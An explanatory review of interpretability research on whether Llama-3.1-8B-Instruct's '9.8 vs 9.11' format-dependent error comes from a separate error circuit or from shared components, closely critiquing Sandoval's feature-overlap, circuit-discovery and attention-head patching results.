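# Shared components or separate circuits behind language models' reasoning errors

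## What is the difference between a separate error circuit and shared components used differently?

Large language models often answer a question correctly in one wording and incorrectly in another with the same meaning. A familiar example is "Which is bigger: 9.8 or 9.11?" In *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, Sandoval (2025) asked this question of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta. The model answered correctly when the prompt ended in "Answer:" but picked 9.11 when the question was between "Q:" and "A:". The weights and the two numbers were the same in both cases, so the change in prompt format must have changed the model's internal computation.

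Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal parts, has two broad accounts of how a model can reason correctly in one run and incorrectly in another. One is that the incorrect run activates a separate error circuit, which stays idle in correct runs. The other is that both runs use the same machinery but differ in which parts are strongly active, when, and what they pass to one another. Sandoval argued for shared machinery because many internal features were active in both runs. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) raised the same question for arithmetic problems written as equations, stories and code, and considered it unresolved when they began.

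### The parts of a model

A language model splits its prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B. The vectors pass through a series of layers, 32 in this model. Each layer computes something from the vector at a given token and adds the result to that vector instead of overwriting it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream.

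Attention heads and multi-layer perceptron (MLP) neurons add vectors to the residual stream. Attention heads carry information between tokens. Without them, the digits of 9.8 could not reach the end of the prompt, where the model has to produce its answer. MLP neurons work on one token at a time. Each neuron computes a single number from the residual stream and adds a fixed vector multiplied by that number. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final token into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary, and usually outputs the token with the highest score.

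The same neuron can be active in two cases and push towards opposite answers, depending on its multiplier. *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) reports an example in CodeLlama-7b, a model for writing code. One neuron's multiplier averages −1.04 when a line of code needs one closing parenthesis, which favours a single parenthesis, and 1.29 when the line needs four, which favours longer strings of parentheses.

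Since the residual stream is a sum, one can ask how much each head or neuron added to the logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust this measure above probabilities or accuracy when the measures disagree, because it moves roughly in step with what each component adds. (A component, here, is any internal part that a researcher can measure or change separately.)

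Single neurons are awkward to interpret, however. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, note that a neuron typically fires for many unrelated concepts, probably because a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, set out the usual picture behind this: a vector of activations is a sum of directions, one for each concept, and there are more directions than dimensions, so they overlap and interfere. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to undo the mixing. It rewrites an activation vector x as

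x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

where b is a constant, each d is a direction from a large learned list, and each z is a coefficient that is zero or positive. The directions are the features. A feature is active in a run when its coefficient is above zero.

Few coefficients should be above zero, or the list would explain nothing. An earlier design, which *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) uses as its baseline, adds a penalty on the size of the coefficients, and somebody has to tune its strength. The TopK rule instead keeps the K largest coefficients and sets all others to zero. *Llama Scope* (2024), the collection of SAEs that Sandoval used, follows the TopK rule, and in his setting K was 50 out of 32,768 features. A feature in fiftieth place can therefore drop off the list merely because another feature's coefficient grew larger than its own.

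An SAE also learns to reconstruct activations regardless of the answer the model will give. Hanna and colleagues stress that some active features have no causal effect on the output. Transcoders, which are closely related to SAEs, predict an MLP's output from its input, so their features describe a step of computation rather than a state, as SAE features do.

### Changing the parts

Researchers find out which components matter by interfering with them. The crudest method is ablation, in which they replace a component's activation with zero, or with its average over many prompts, and check what the model can no longer do. Activation patching is more selective. The researcher runs the model on a donor prompt and saves the activations, then runs it on a target prompt, replaces one activation with the saved one, and recomputes everything after it. The effect of the patch is the change in the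 logit difference.

Copying activations from a correct run into an incorrect one shows which activations are sufficient to restore the right answer, and copying in the opposite direction shows which are necessary for it. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with two components that feed a third. If the third requires both inputs, restoring only one has no effect, but corrupting either one breaks the answer. If the third can work from either input, restoring one is enough, and corrupting one does no harm. Real models have this kind of redundancy in "backup" heads, which take over when a researcher disables the usual ones.

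Patches also succeed more easily later in the model, because the outputs of late components already reflect what earlier components did in the donor run. Copying the whole residual stream after the last layer would reproduce the donor run's answer whatever caused the error, so fixing an error with a late patch is weak evidence about its cause.

Patching every neuron one by one is slow, so many studies estimate the effect by attribution. In attribution patching the estimate is

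effect ≈ (donor activation − target activation) × gradient

where the gradient is the rate at which the output measure changes with that activation. This is a straight-line approximation, cheap and sometimes wrong, and Naganna and colleagues used it only to shortlist neurons before patching the shortlisted ones exactly.

A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out a task. The standard test is to replace the activations of everything outside the circuit and check that the model still behaves as before. Listing which features are active does not test whether they form a circuit.

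### Four hypotheses and what each predicts

Two runs of a language model can use shared components differently in more than one way. They can also use different components even if the model has no separate error circuit. There are four hypotheses to distinguish.

A separate error circuit is a set of components that produces the wrong answer and that correct runs do not use. Under shared use, the same components produce both right and wrong answers, at different strengths or with different connections, and none of them is faulty. Under competition, sound components (which favour the right answer) and faulty ones (which favour a wrong answer) are active in both correct and incorrect runs, and the answer depends on which group has the stronger effect. Under failure to recruit, the components that would produce the right answer are inactive, and the model answers using the others.

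| Hypothesis | Feature overlap of a correct and an incorrect run | Copying activations from the correct run | Removing components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate error circuit | Low where the answer takes shape; some influential features are active only in the incorrect run | Repairs the error only if the copy also silences the error circuit | Removing the error circuit ends the error and leaves correct runs intact |
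| Shared use | High; strengths or connections differ | Copying the shared components' activations repairs the error | Removing the shared components ruins both runs |
| Competition | High; the balance of strengths differs | Each copied component shifts the logit difference part of the way | Removing the faulty components repairs the error; removing the sound ones harms correct runs |
| Failure to recruit | Reduced; some influential features are active only in the correct run | Copying the missing activations repairs the error if later layers can use them | Removing parts from the incorrect run does not help |

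Models may not fit neatly into these categories. Shared use and failure to recruit differ in degree, since a component at a twentieth of its usual strength could be counted as either shared or missing. The TopK cut-off makes that classification even more arbitrary.

The closest thing to a sign of a separate error circuit comes from GPT-2 small. Its best-known circuit completes sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) ran this circuit with the other attention heads ablated. It agreed with the full model on 99.34% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 14.22% of the 225 it got wrong. This suggests that most of the errors depended on something outside the circuit.

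When the researchers restored 63 omitted contributions (each from a given head at a given position), the circuit reproduced 75.11% of the errors, leaving about a quarter unexplained, and its agreement on correct prompts fell by only 0.41 percentage points. The restored heads mainly alter the signals that reach heads already in the circuit. Feeding one of these altered signals into the name-copying heads made them write the wrong name on 120 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. The heads that write the wrong name are therefore largely the same ones that write the right name on other prompts, which points to shared components influenced by contributions from outside the original circuit rather than a separate error circuit.

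Naganna and colleagues offer the most direct evidence for a purer form of shared use. They found neurons in Llama-3-8B that mattered in all three formats, then copied those neurons' activations from a run that solved a sum into a run that had failed on the same sum in another format. This corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, while copying random neurons had almost no effect. But they copied neurons late in the model, from layer 16 onwards at the final token, and a simple classifier could already read the answer there from layer 19. Part of what they copied may therefore have been the finished answer. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) makes the general point that a successful restoration shows the intervention works, but the natural failure may have happened through a different mechanism.

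Rai and colleagues argue that sound and faulty components compete within the model. They tested seven models on closing the right number of parentheses in a line of code and scored each head and neuron as if it were answering alone. One head in CodeLlama-7b was right almost every time, while the whole model averaged 96%. Most components were reliable only on a narrow range of inputs and added noise elsewhere. Multiplying the outputs of the ten best heads by a factor between 1.1 and 2 raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 0% to about 100% on the harder versions of the task. This shows that the model already had sound heads. It is weaker evidence that faulty components caused the errors, because amplifying good heads would also help a model that had only used them too weakly. Removing the supposedly faulty components would test that more directly.

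The best evidence that models err by failing to recruit a circuit comes from comparing sums written in digits with the same sums written in words. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) located the units that 13 models use for sums in digits. They then measured how strongly the models used those units on each worded problem by summing the units' attributions, a measure they call circuit loading. Accuracy was close to zero when loading was low and rose when it was high, but many errors remained even at high loading, so failure to recruit the circuit can explain only some of the errors.

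### Why a count of shared features cannot decide

A made-up example shows the difficulty. Suppose two features settle the decimal question. One tracks numerical size and adds its coefficient to the logit difference in favour of 9.8; the other tracks the number of digits and subtracts its coefficient. In the correct run the coefficients are 5 and 3, so the difference is 2 and the model answers 9.8. In the incorrect run they are 5 and 8, so the difference is −3 and the model answers wrongly. Both features are active in both runs and compete with each other. Deleting the digit-counting feature would fix the error without harming the correct run.

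The model might instead have a single comparison mechanism that works perfectly. Earlier layers supply it with 0.8 and 0.11 in the correct run and with 8 and 11 in the incorrect run. The same features may again be active in both runs, with only their strengths changed, but deleting the comparison mechanism would leave the model unable to answer in either format. In both this case and the previous one, the overlap is complete, and copying all the coefficients from the correct run would fix the error. The two cases can be distinguished by removing components or by measuring which way each one pushes in each run.

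A list of components also leaves out the connections between them. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), an automatically found circuit for the John-and-Mary task included at least 90% of the components of the hand-made circuit but recovered 0% of the model's performance. Patching one component at a time can miss connections too, if two components have a joint effect that appears only when both change.

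Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, calculated how large this blind spot can be. For idealised straight-line connections and cubic formulas, single patches leave 30.0% of the dimensions of the possible formulas untested with two components, and 71.4% with five. The blind spot need not matter much in practice, since when they changed two connected heads together in the John-and-Mary circuit, the later head's effect typically moved by only 2.62% of its usual size. But this can't be assumed to hold for a run that goes wrong, because altered connections are one possible cause of the error.

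How to repair a model depends on which hypothesis is true. If errors come from a separate circuit, one can remove it with little harm to the rest of the model. Under competition, one can turn the faulty components down or the sound ones up, though a component that adds noise on one task may be reliable on another. Under shared use, there is no faulty component to remove, so the repair has to change what the components receive or how strongly they respond. If the model never recruited the right components, the repair has to get them working, for instance by rewriting the problem in a format that the model handles well.

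## What did the study of "9.8 or 9.11" find inside Llama?

Sandoval compared correct and incorrect runs of the same question in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. He counted the features the runs shared, measured how strongly a few of them were active, and checked whether the two answers depended on the same connections. He concluded that the model has no separate error circuit for this question. Some of his figures conflict with one another, and a few of these conflicts affect that conclusion.

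### One question in three formats

The simple format ends in "Answer:", the Q&A format uses "Q:" and "A:", and the chat format wraps the question in the markers that normally separate a user's message from the model's reply. Over 1,000 runs of each format, Sandoval reports an error rate of 0% for simple and 100% for Q&A. For chat, he reports 95% in one place and 100% in others.

The 1,000 runs are closer to one observation than to a thousand, because he set the temperature to zero. At that setting the model always outputs its highest-scoring token, so the same prompt should nearly always get the same answer, and a rate of 95% is hard to explain. He also compared six model families and sizes, running each model ten times, but he lists error rates such as 85% and 95%, which ten runs can't produce.

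He also tried four other pairs of numbers. The model answered correctly in both the simple and the Q&A format for 8.7 and 8.12, for 7.85 and 7.9, and for 3.4 and 3.25. For 10.9 and 10.11, it was wrong in the Q&A format and "unclear" in the simple one. Only 9.8 and 9.11 showed a clean reversal between formats. An explanation of the error should also explain why the model gets 8.7 and 8.12 right, since that pair has the same digit pattern.

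The paper is also unclear about which prompts he compared. In an appendix on his neuron experiments, he says the "Q: … A:" prompt is the one that always produces the right answer, but in the main text it always fails. For the feature counts, he does not say whether the incorrect run used the Q&A or the chat format.

### Where the two runs diverge

Sandoval followed the answer as it formed using the logit lens, which converts the residual stream at an intermediate layer into logits as if that layer were the last. The runs in the simple and Q&A formats looked similar until layer 25. At that layer, "9" became the top prediction in the simple format, with a probability reported as 22.2% in the paper's text but 58.5% in the accompanying figure. In the Q&A format, the top prediction was "both", at 36.5%, and "9" had only 0.3%.

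He interprets the rise of "9" as the model committing to the right answer, because "9" is the first token of 9.8. But "9" is also the first token of 9.11, and the wrong answers he describes begin "9.11 is bigger". At layer 25, the logit lens shows only that the model was about to name a number in one format and was leaning towards a different opening in the other. The model chooses between 8 and 11 two tokens later, so the measurement doesn't support his claim that the error becomes irreversible at layer 25.

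He found an earlier difference at layer 6. This layer's direct contribution to the logits differed more between the formats than any other layer's, with a KL divergence (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) of 2.499. He takes this as a sign that the model detects the format early. That is plausible, but two differently worded prompts would produce some early difference even if the model answered both correctly.

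### Digits, tokens and the size of a number

Sandoval cites Levy and Geva's *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) for a likely source of such errors. Levy and Geva noticed that when a language model gets a sum wrong, it often gets just one digit wrong. For 132 + 238 + 324 + 139, which is 833, a model is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 834. When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers at a time, most of its errors were multiples of 10 or 100.

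Levy and Geva found a similar pattern when they asked the model to compare pairs of whole numbers below 1,000 that differed in a single digit. It got 6% of pairs wrong when the units differed, 3% when the tens differed and 8% when the hundreds differed. If the model compared numbers by size, numbers several hundred apart should have been much easier to compare than numbers a few units apart.

They then trained probes, which are simple functions that read a property off a model's activations. Each probe placed a digit t on a circle, at the point

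(cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10))

so that 9 is next to 0. On numbers left out of training, the probes recovered every digit 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. A probe that tried to read the whole number at once succeeded less than 1% of the time.

The researchers tested whether the model uses these representations by giving Llama 3 8B prompts of the form "375 + 0 =" and altering one digit's representation at layer 3 to shift that digit by five. The model output exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases and came close in about half. A random number would be exactly right 0.1% of the time. So the digit representations affect the output, though the model may well hold the number in other forms too.

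Levy and Geva tested only whole numbers, so applying their finding to 9.8 and 9.11 is a guess. Comparing the two decimals digit by digit would give the right answer, since eight tenths are more than one tenth. To get it wrong, the model has to treat the parts after the point as the whole numbers 8 and 11.

Tokenization could cause that. Llama 3 has a single token for every whole number from 0 to 999, so its tokenizer would split 9.11 into "9", "." and "11". *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026), a survey of how models handle basic number tasks, attributes the error of ranking 9.11 above 9.9 to this kind of splitting. The survey's evidence is indirect: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 have different weaknesses on number tasks, but these models differ in much more than their tokenizers.

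Neither account fits Sandoval's results well. The numbers have the same digits and presumably the same tokens in every format, so neither account explains why ending the prompt in "Answer:" helps. And 8.12 should split the same way as 9.11, yet the model handled it correctly in both formats. A cause specific to 9.11 would fit better. Sandoval recounts that the makers of Monitor, a tool for inspecting a model's neurons, traced the error to neurons associated with the September 11 attacks and with Bible verses, and reduced the error rate by 21% by turning these neurons down. The association with the attacks could explain why 9.11 is harder than 8.12, but it doesn't explain the effect of the format.

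Llama might also compare the numbers correctly and still answer wrongly. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) tested pairs written in different notations, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580, in a "Q: … A:" layout. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations at the end of the prompt identified the larger number 94.8% of the time, but the model's own answers were right only 55.1% of the time, even with a worked example in the prompt.

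The probe shows that the information was present, but not that the model used it. The decimal error may also have a different cause, since the models Yuchi and colleagues tested made no errors when both numbers were in the same notation. Their training results do suggest that Llama's weakness was in using the comparison. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its accuracy to 96.4%, and additional training to make the internal comparison clearer did not help (95.8%).

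### How many features the runs share

For each layer, Sandoval listed the top 20 SAE features of the correct run and the top 20 of the incorrect run, presumably those with the largest coefficients. Feature overlap is the number of features on both lists divided by 20.

| Layer | On both lists | Only on the incorrect run's list | Only on the correct run's list | Feature overlap (shared ÷ 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
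| 7 | 2 | 18 | 18 | 10% |
| 10 | 16 | 4 | 4 | 80% |
| 13 | 8 | 12 | 12 | 40% |
| 14 | 12 | 8 | 8 | 60% |
| 25 | 12 | 8 | 8 | 60% |
| 31 | 16 | 4 | 4 | 80% |

He describes the pattern as "separate then re-entangle". Overlap is about 60% in layers 0 to 6, drops to 10% at layers 7 and 8, and jumps to 80% at layer 10. He thinks the model first represents the two formats separately, then uses the same features for both again, at different strengths. Copying attention outputs from the correct run at layer 10 also repaired the answer, so he treats that layer as the point where the error can still be undone.

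This description ends at layer 10, but the table also covers later layers. Overlap falls from 80% at layer 10 to 40% by layer 13 and then rises again, so the runs separate and come together twice. He also calls layer 10 the layer with the highest overlap, although layer 31 has the same overlap.

Sandoval summarises the overlap as 40% to 60%. Only three of the six layers fall in that range. The average is 55%, so the summary roughly describes the middle, but it leaves out layer 7, which fits his conclusion worst because the runs had almost nothing in common there. He did not establish where the answer forms, so the count could support separate processing, if it forms around layer 7, or shared components, if it forms at layer 10.

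Comparing layers is risky because *Llama Scope* has a separate SAE for each layer, with its own features, and some SAEs may represent prompt format in more detail than others. If he used the residual-stream SAEs, a change from 2 shared features to 16 within three layers is surprisingly large, because each layer only adds to what is already in the stream. Some of that change may therefore come from the SAEs and not from the model. He also does not specify which token's activations he compared.

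The figure for layer 31 is probably the least reliable. *Llama Scope* trained its SAEs on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, before the model was trained to chat. It found that the residual-stream SAEs worked about as well on the chat version at every layer except 31.

The cut-off at 20 matters too. About 50 features are active at a typical token, so more than half of them are missing from each list. A feature that appears only on the incorrect run's list may also have been active in the correct run, in twenty-first place. *Llama Scope* softens the TopK rule by replacing it with a threshold after training, but counting only the top 20 brings a fixed cut-off back. (How much overlap two unrelated prompts would show is a separate matter, and he gives no such baseline.)

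### How strongly the shared features were active

Sandoval looked for the difference between the runs in the coefficients of their shared features. Feature 25523 had a coefficient of 15.1 in the incorrect run and 9.8 in the correct run, about 1.5 times as much. Feature 22441 had 4.6 in the incorrect run and 2.8 in the correct run, about 1.6 times as much. Later, at layer 29, feature 26231 was weaker in the incorrect run, at 6.8 against 19.0. He infers that the failing format amplifies some shared features and then suppresses others that might have corrected the answer.

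It is unclear what the first two features represent. The main text places them at layer 10 and describes 25523 as detecting the Q&A format and 22441 as detecting the start of a question. An appendix places them at layer 13 and describes them as handling numbers. Both passages give nearly the same ratios, so they seem to describe the same measurements. But each layer's SAE has its own numbering, so feature 25523 at layer 10 and feature 25523 at layer 13 are different features, and at least one of the two descriptions must be wrong.

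A feature that detects "Q:" and "A:" should be stronger in a prompt that contains them, whether or not the model answers correctly, so its amplification would explain little about the error. A number feature that responds more strongly to the same two numbers would be much better evidence that the format disturbs the comparison.

Sandoval labelled 20 features, ten as numerical and ten as related to format. Some labels describe a role in the error, such as "length confusion" for feature 6012 and "error blocker" for feature 20139, which he describes as preventing correction. He acknowledges that he based the labels on when features are active and did not test them causally. This is a serious limitation for labels that describe a role, because only changing a feature can show whether it prevents a correction. The other labels also need some caution, since *Llama Scope* found no clear meaning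 for about 10% of the features checked by hand.

The same applies to feature 26231. By layer 29, the model may already be moving toward a different answer, which could lower the coefficient. Raising the coefficient to 19.0 in the incorrect run would have tested this directly, but he does not report trying it.

### The connections behind the two answers

Sandoval reports that the circuits for the correct and incorrect answers shared 100% of their "primary edges" (connections). This is probably the result most relevant to the idea of a separate circuit. He used ACDC, an automatic method for finding circuits introduced in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023).

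An edge is a connection from one component to another. ACDC starts with the whole model and works backwards from the output. For each edge, it replaces the signal with the one from a corrupted prompt, in which the task is absent, and removes the edge permanently if

D(model, circuit without the edge) − D(model, circuit) < τ

where D is the KL divergence between the outputs and τ is a threshold that the researcher chooses. The remaining edges form the circuit. For prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges.

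The result depends heavily on the settings. With a very low threshold, ACDC keeps most edges, so any two circuits it finds will largely overlap. The choice of corrupted prompts also matters. Conmy and colleagues found that the method did poorly on two tiny models with known algorithms when they replaced signals with those from corrupted prompts, but recovered both perfectly when they used zeros. The researcher also decides what counts as a component. If the components are whole layers, there are few edges to choose from, so almost any two circuits will use the same ones.

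Sandoval calls his analysis "coarse-grained". He does not give the threshold, the corrupted prompts or the number of edges, and he does not define "primary". Full overlap would be strong evidence for shared components if it covered hundreds of edges between heads, but not if it covered only a handful of edges between layers.

He did find differences when he looked at individual neurons. At layer 25, neuron 788 was five times as active for the correct answer, and neuron 1384 was four times as active for the incorrect one. He describes them as switches within a shared circuit. They could equally be differences that a coarse analysis overlooks.

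### From shared features to "orchestration"

Sandoval concludes that the error comes from "differential orchestration of shared components", meaning that the same features produce both answers, depending on how strongly they are active. He adds that removing the faulty features would also damage correct runs, and cites his failed attempt to correct the answer by changing eight neurons.

His evidence counts against the simplest version of a separate error circuit, in which a whole set of idle components switches on for the wrong answer. At layer 10, most of the top features were on both lists. But four were only on the incorrect run's list, and he did not measure how much any feature contributed to the answer. If those four were decisive, there could still be a small error circuit despite the 80% overlap.

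His description of layer 10 also fits competition between features better than shared use of the same features. He writes that format features "oppose" numerical features and override them when the model fails. If so, turning down the format features should correct the answer and leave the numerical comparison intact. That prediction contradicts his claim that the two kinds of features are too entangled to treat separately. He did not try this with the SAE features.

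Sandoval posted the study on 26 August 2025, and as of early December 2026 there appears to be no revised version, published reply or replication. He links to his code, but his link to the stored activations still has a placeholder where the username should be. A short summary from his university, NYU Tandon's *Researchers fix Llama-3.1-8B reasoning errors with 8 even attention heads*, wrongly reports a 60% improvement in accuracy. In the study, 60% is the share of an attention pattern that he had to replace for the repair to work.

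## Did transplanting attention outputs repair the decimal error?

Sandoval also used activation patching to test which components the answer depends on, copying activations from the run that answered 9.8 into the run that answered 9.11. He reports that copying the attention output of layer 10 alone repaired the answer every time, and that the repair came entirely from that layer's even-numbered heads. The repair may well be real for this one question, although it is unclear exactly what he copied. The claim about even-numbered heads is much harder to believe.

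### What he copied and what happened

Sandoval first copied whole layers, from 20 to 30, from the simple format into the Q&A format, and the model produced gibberish such as "://://php". He then copied only the attention output, which is what a layer's heads add to the residual stream, and let that layer's MLP and all later layers respond to it. At layers 6 to 9, the answer stayed wrong or became ambiguous. At layer 10, it was right in all 1,000 runs. From layer 11 to layer 28, it was wrong again.

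| Activations copied into the Q&A run | Runs repaired |
|---|---|
| All of layer 10 | 0% |
| MLP output at layer 10 | 0% |
| Attention output at layer 9 or 11 | 0% |
| Attention output at layer 10, all 32 heads | 100% |
| Any 8 or more of the 16 even-numbered heads at layer 10 | 100% |
| 7 or fewer even-numbered heads | 0% |
| Any number of odd-numbered heads | 0% |

He also reversed the transplant, copying attention outputs from the Q&A run into the simple one, and the model then gave the wrong answer every time. This pair of results is the strongest evidence in the study. If another part of the model could have done the same job, the reverse transplant should have caused few errors.

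Later layers work only from the residual stream, so replacing all of it at layer 25 would make the rest of the run identical to the donor run, and the model would answer 9.8. The gibberish therefore suggests that the copy was incomplete or ended up in the wrong place, whereas Sandoval concludes that the two formats have incompatible internal representations.

A likely cause, based on an appendix, is that he copied activations by position, up to the length of the shorter prompt. The Q&A prompt has an extra "Q:" at the front, so the activation for "Which" would land on "Q", and every later one would also land two tokens too early. The last two tokens, including the one where the model starts its answer, would probably get no copied activations. The layer-10 transplant has the same problem, so it is hard to say what repaired the answer.

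He also describes the transplant in two different ways, sometimes as copying attention outputs and sometimes as copying attention patterns. A head's output at token i is

output = O × (a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aᵢvᵢ)

where each v is a "value", a vector the head computes from one of the tokens up to i, and O is a fixed matrix. The weights a add up to 1 and determine how much the head reads from each token. The head sets them by comparing a "query" vector from token i with a "key" vector from each token. These weights are the attention pattern.

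Copying a head's attention pattern from the donor run changes which tokens the head attends to but keeps the target run's values. Copying the head's output replaces the whole weighted sum of values, which also brings in any information about the numbers that the donor run has already computed. If copying the pattern alone repairs the error, the Q&A format must be misdirecting attention. A repair from copying the output would be weaker evidence of that.

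### Format or number comparison

Sandoval's experiment can't support his description of the even heads as the model's machinery for comparing numbers, because both prompts contain the same numbers. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching finds only the components that process what differs between two prompts. In their example, copying activations from "Il Colosseo è dentro" into "The Colosseum is in" shows where a model stores the language of the prompt, but may miss the components that recall the city, since the model may recall it the same way for both prompts.

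The two runs here differ in format, so copying the output of a head that compares the numbers identically in both would have no effect, however important the head is. Finding such heads would require keeping the format fixed and copying between prompts with different numbers, such as "9.8 or 9.11" and "9.8 or 9.91".

He suggests that layer 10 is special because its heads attend unusually strongly to the token that marks the start of the prompt. Many of these heads may therefore do very little. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* that the first token often receives the most attention despite having little meaning, which suggests that some heads are inactive.

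The transplant may therefore have worked by suppressing heads that pass on the format, without supplying anything the Q&A run lacked. Replacing the attention output at layer 10 with its average over many prompts would test this. If that also repaired the error, the model would not need anything from the correct run, and competition between components would be a better explanation than failure to recruit them.

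### Why would even-numbered heads matter?

A head's number is only its position in the model's weight matrices. Llama arranges its heads in groups, but the groups don't separate even-numbered heads from odd-numbered ones.

In ordinary attention, every head has its own queries, keys and values. Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023), in *GQA*, introduced grouped-query attention, in which several heads keep separate queries but share one set of keys and values. This makes the model faster because it loads fewer keys and values for each token it produces. According to Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the 8B model has 32 heads and 8 sets of keys and values per layer, so four heads share each set.

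Neighbouring heads share keys and values. PyTorch's *Added Grouped Query Attention to scaled_dot_product_attention API* describes how the software repeats each set to match the number of heads. Heads 0 to 3 use one set, heads 4 to 7 the next, and so on. Every group contains two even heads and two odd ones, so any selection of even heads can be matched with a selection of odd heads that reads the same keys and values.

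Swapping heads 0 and 1, along with their weights, would also leave the model's outputs unchanged, so there is no evident reason why training would put a skill in even-numbered heads. If exactly 16 of the 32 heads mattered and their positions were random, the chance that they would be the 16 even ones would be about 1 in 601 million. An error in the code that selects heads seems far more likely.

Such errors are easy to make in this model. *Weight Patching* (2026), which changes the weights of individual heads, had to handle Llama-3.1-8B differently from Llama-2-13B because groups of heads in Llama-3.1-8B share keys and values. But mixing up the groups alone would change even and odd heads together, so it wouldn't create a split between them.

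Sandoval's results also conflict with each other. In his introduction, he writes that the repair needs all 32 heads and that no subset achieves even partial success, but he later reports that eight are enough. A figure caption gives every even head a 100% success rate when used individually, which contradicts both the threshold of eight and his table, where single heads have a 0% success rate. The head whose attention differed most between the formats was head 27, an odd-numbered head.

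### How a smooth change can look like a sharp threshold

Sandoval interprets the jump between seven and eight heads as a switch between "discrete computational modes". A gradual effect could produce the same jump. Suppose the logit difference in favour of the right answer starts at −3 in the Q&A run, and each transplanted head adds 0.4. With k heads,

logit difference = −3 + 0.4k

Transplanting the outputs of seven attention heads brings the right answer's margin over the wrong one to −0.2, and adding an eighth brings it to +0.2. At temperature 0, that raises the success rate from 0% to 100%, though the eighth head contributed no more than any other.

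The same reasoning applies to the 60% threshold. Sandoval replaced the attention pattern in steps of 10%, which repaired no errors below 60% and all of them at 60% or above. If the logit difference rose in a straight line from −3 at 0% replacement to 2.5 at 100%, it would be −0.25 at 50% and +0.3 at 60%, so the answer would flip between those two steps. Layers 9 and 11 may also have moved the logit difference most of the way toward the correct answer without changing the output.

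Heimersheim and Nanda warn that scoring answers only as right or wrong can make one contributor look decisive just because it moved the model past the threshold between the two. Even two continuous measures can give different results. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that patches to GPT-2 XL at the last token of a subject's name seemed to matter much more when measured by probability than by logit difference.

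A gradual effect would not explain why every set of eight heads works and every set of seven fails. Suppose half of the even heads add 0.5 each and the other half add 0.3. The seven strongest would add 3.5, enough to repair the answer, while the eight weakest would add only 2.4. The threshold could hold exactly only if the heads contributed almost equally.

He probably didn't test this thoroughly. He writes that he tried every combination of 1 to 16 even heads and every combination of 1 to 16 odd heads, with 50 runs each, which would be 131,070 combinations and about 6.55 million runs. Yet he reports "more than 3,000" trials in total and four to five hours of computing. Running each combination just once in five hours would have required about seven runs a second. He probably tested only a sample, but he doesn't say how large it was or how he chose it.

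He explains the threshold with five SAE features that he considers necessary for comparing numbers. Each even head supposedly contributes to two or three of them, so any eight heads would guarantee all five, while seven would guarantee only four.

His explanation is inconsistent with his report that no set of seven heads repaired the error. If every set of eight heads activates a given feature, at most seven of the 16 even heads can fail to contribute to it, so a set of seven can miss that feature only if it consists of those seven heads. With five features, at most five of the 11,440 possible sets of seven could fail. If his explanation were right, almost every set of seven would repair the error.

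The links between heads and features are also uncertain, because he inferred them from correlations. Causal tests can mislead too. In *zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this 1*, a small hobby experiment on Gemma-2-2B, setting one head's output to zero reduced a feature's activation by 57%, but replacing that output with its average increased the activation by 7%.

### One question repeated a thousand times

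Sandoval gives a 95% confidence interval of 99.7% to 100% for the repair's success rate, assuming 1,000 independent trials. If the true rate were below 99.7%, 1,000 successes in a row would occur less than 5% of the time. But the trials all repeated one prompt at temperature 0, so the interval provides almost no information about other prompts.

The number of different questions is a better guide. Of the five number pairs he tried, the Q&A format produced the error in two, and the transplant repaired it for 9.8 and 9.11 but not for 10.9 and 10.11. If each pair counts as one trial, one success in two gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 99% for the success rate.

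Sandoval nevertheless reports that the repair generalised to 80% of pairs ("4/5"). This apparently includes the three pairs that the model already answered correctly without the transplant. He doesn't report whether those answers stayed correct after it. He suggests that the repair failed on 10.9 and 10.11 because of how the tokenizer handles two-digit numbers, but 10 should be a single token in Llama 3, just as 9 is.

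The order of the numbers may also confound the result. In both pairs that produced the error, the right answer is the number the question mentions first. A transplant that merely made the model favour the first number would look like a repair.

The confusion over prompts also affects the transplant. In the appendix, the target is the chat format and the donor appears to be the "Q: … A:" prompt, which should itself have produced the wrong answer.

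### What would survive, and what a replication should do

If the claim about even heads were wrong, the result of transplanting all 32 heads could still be right, since it does not depend on how the heads are numbered. It would show that the format affects this answer through the attention output at layer 10. The feature counts would also stay the same. But the five-feature explanation would fail, and so would much of the support for labelling some features as numerical and others as format-related, because Sandoval tied numerical features to even heads and format features to odd heads.

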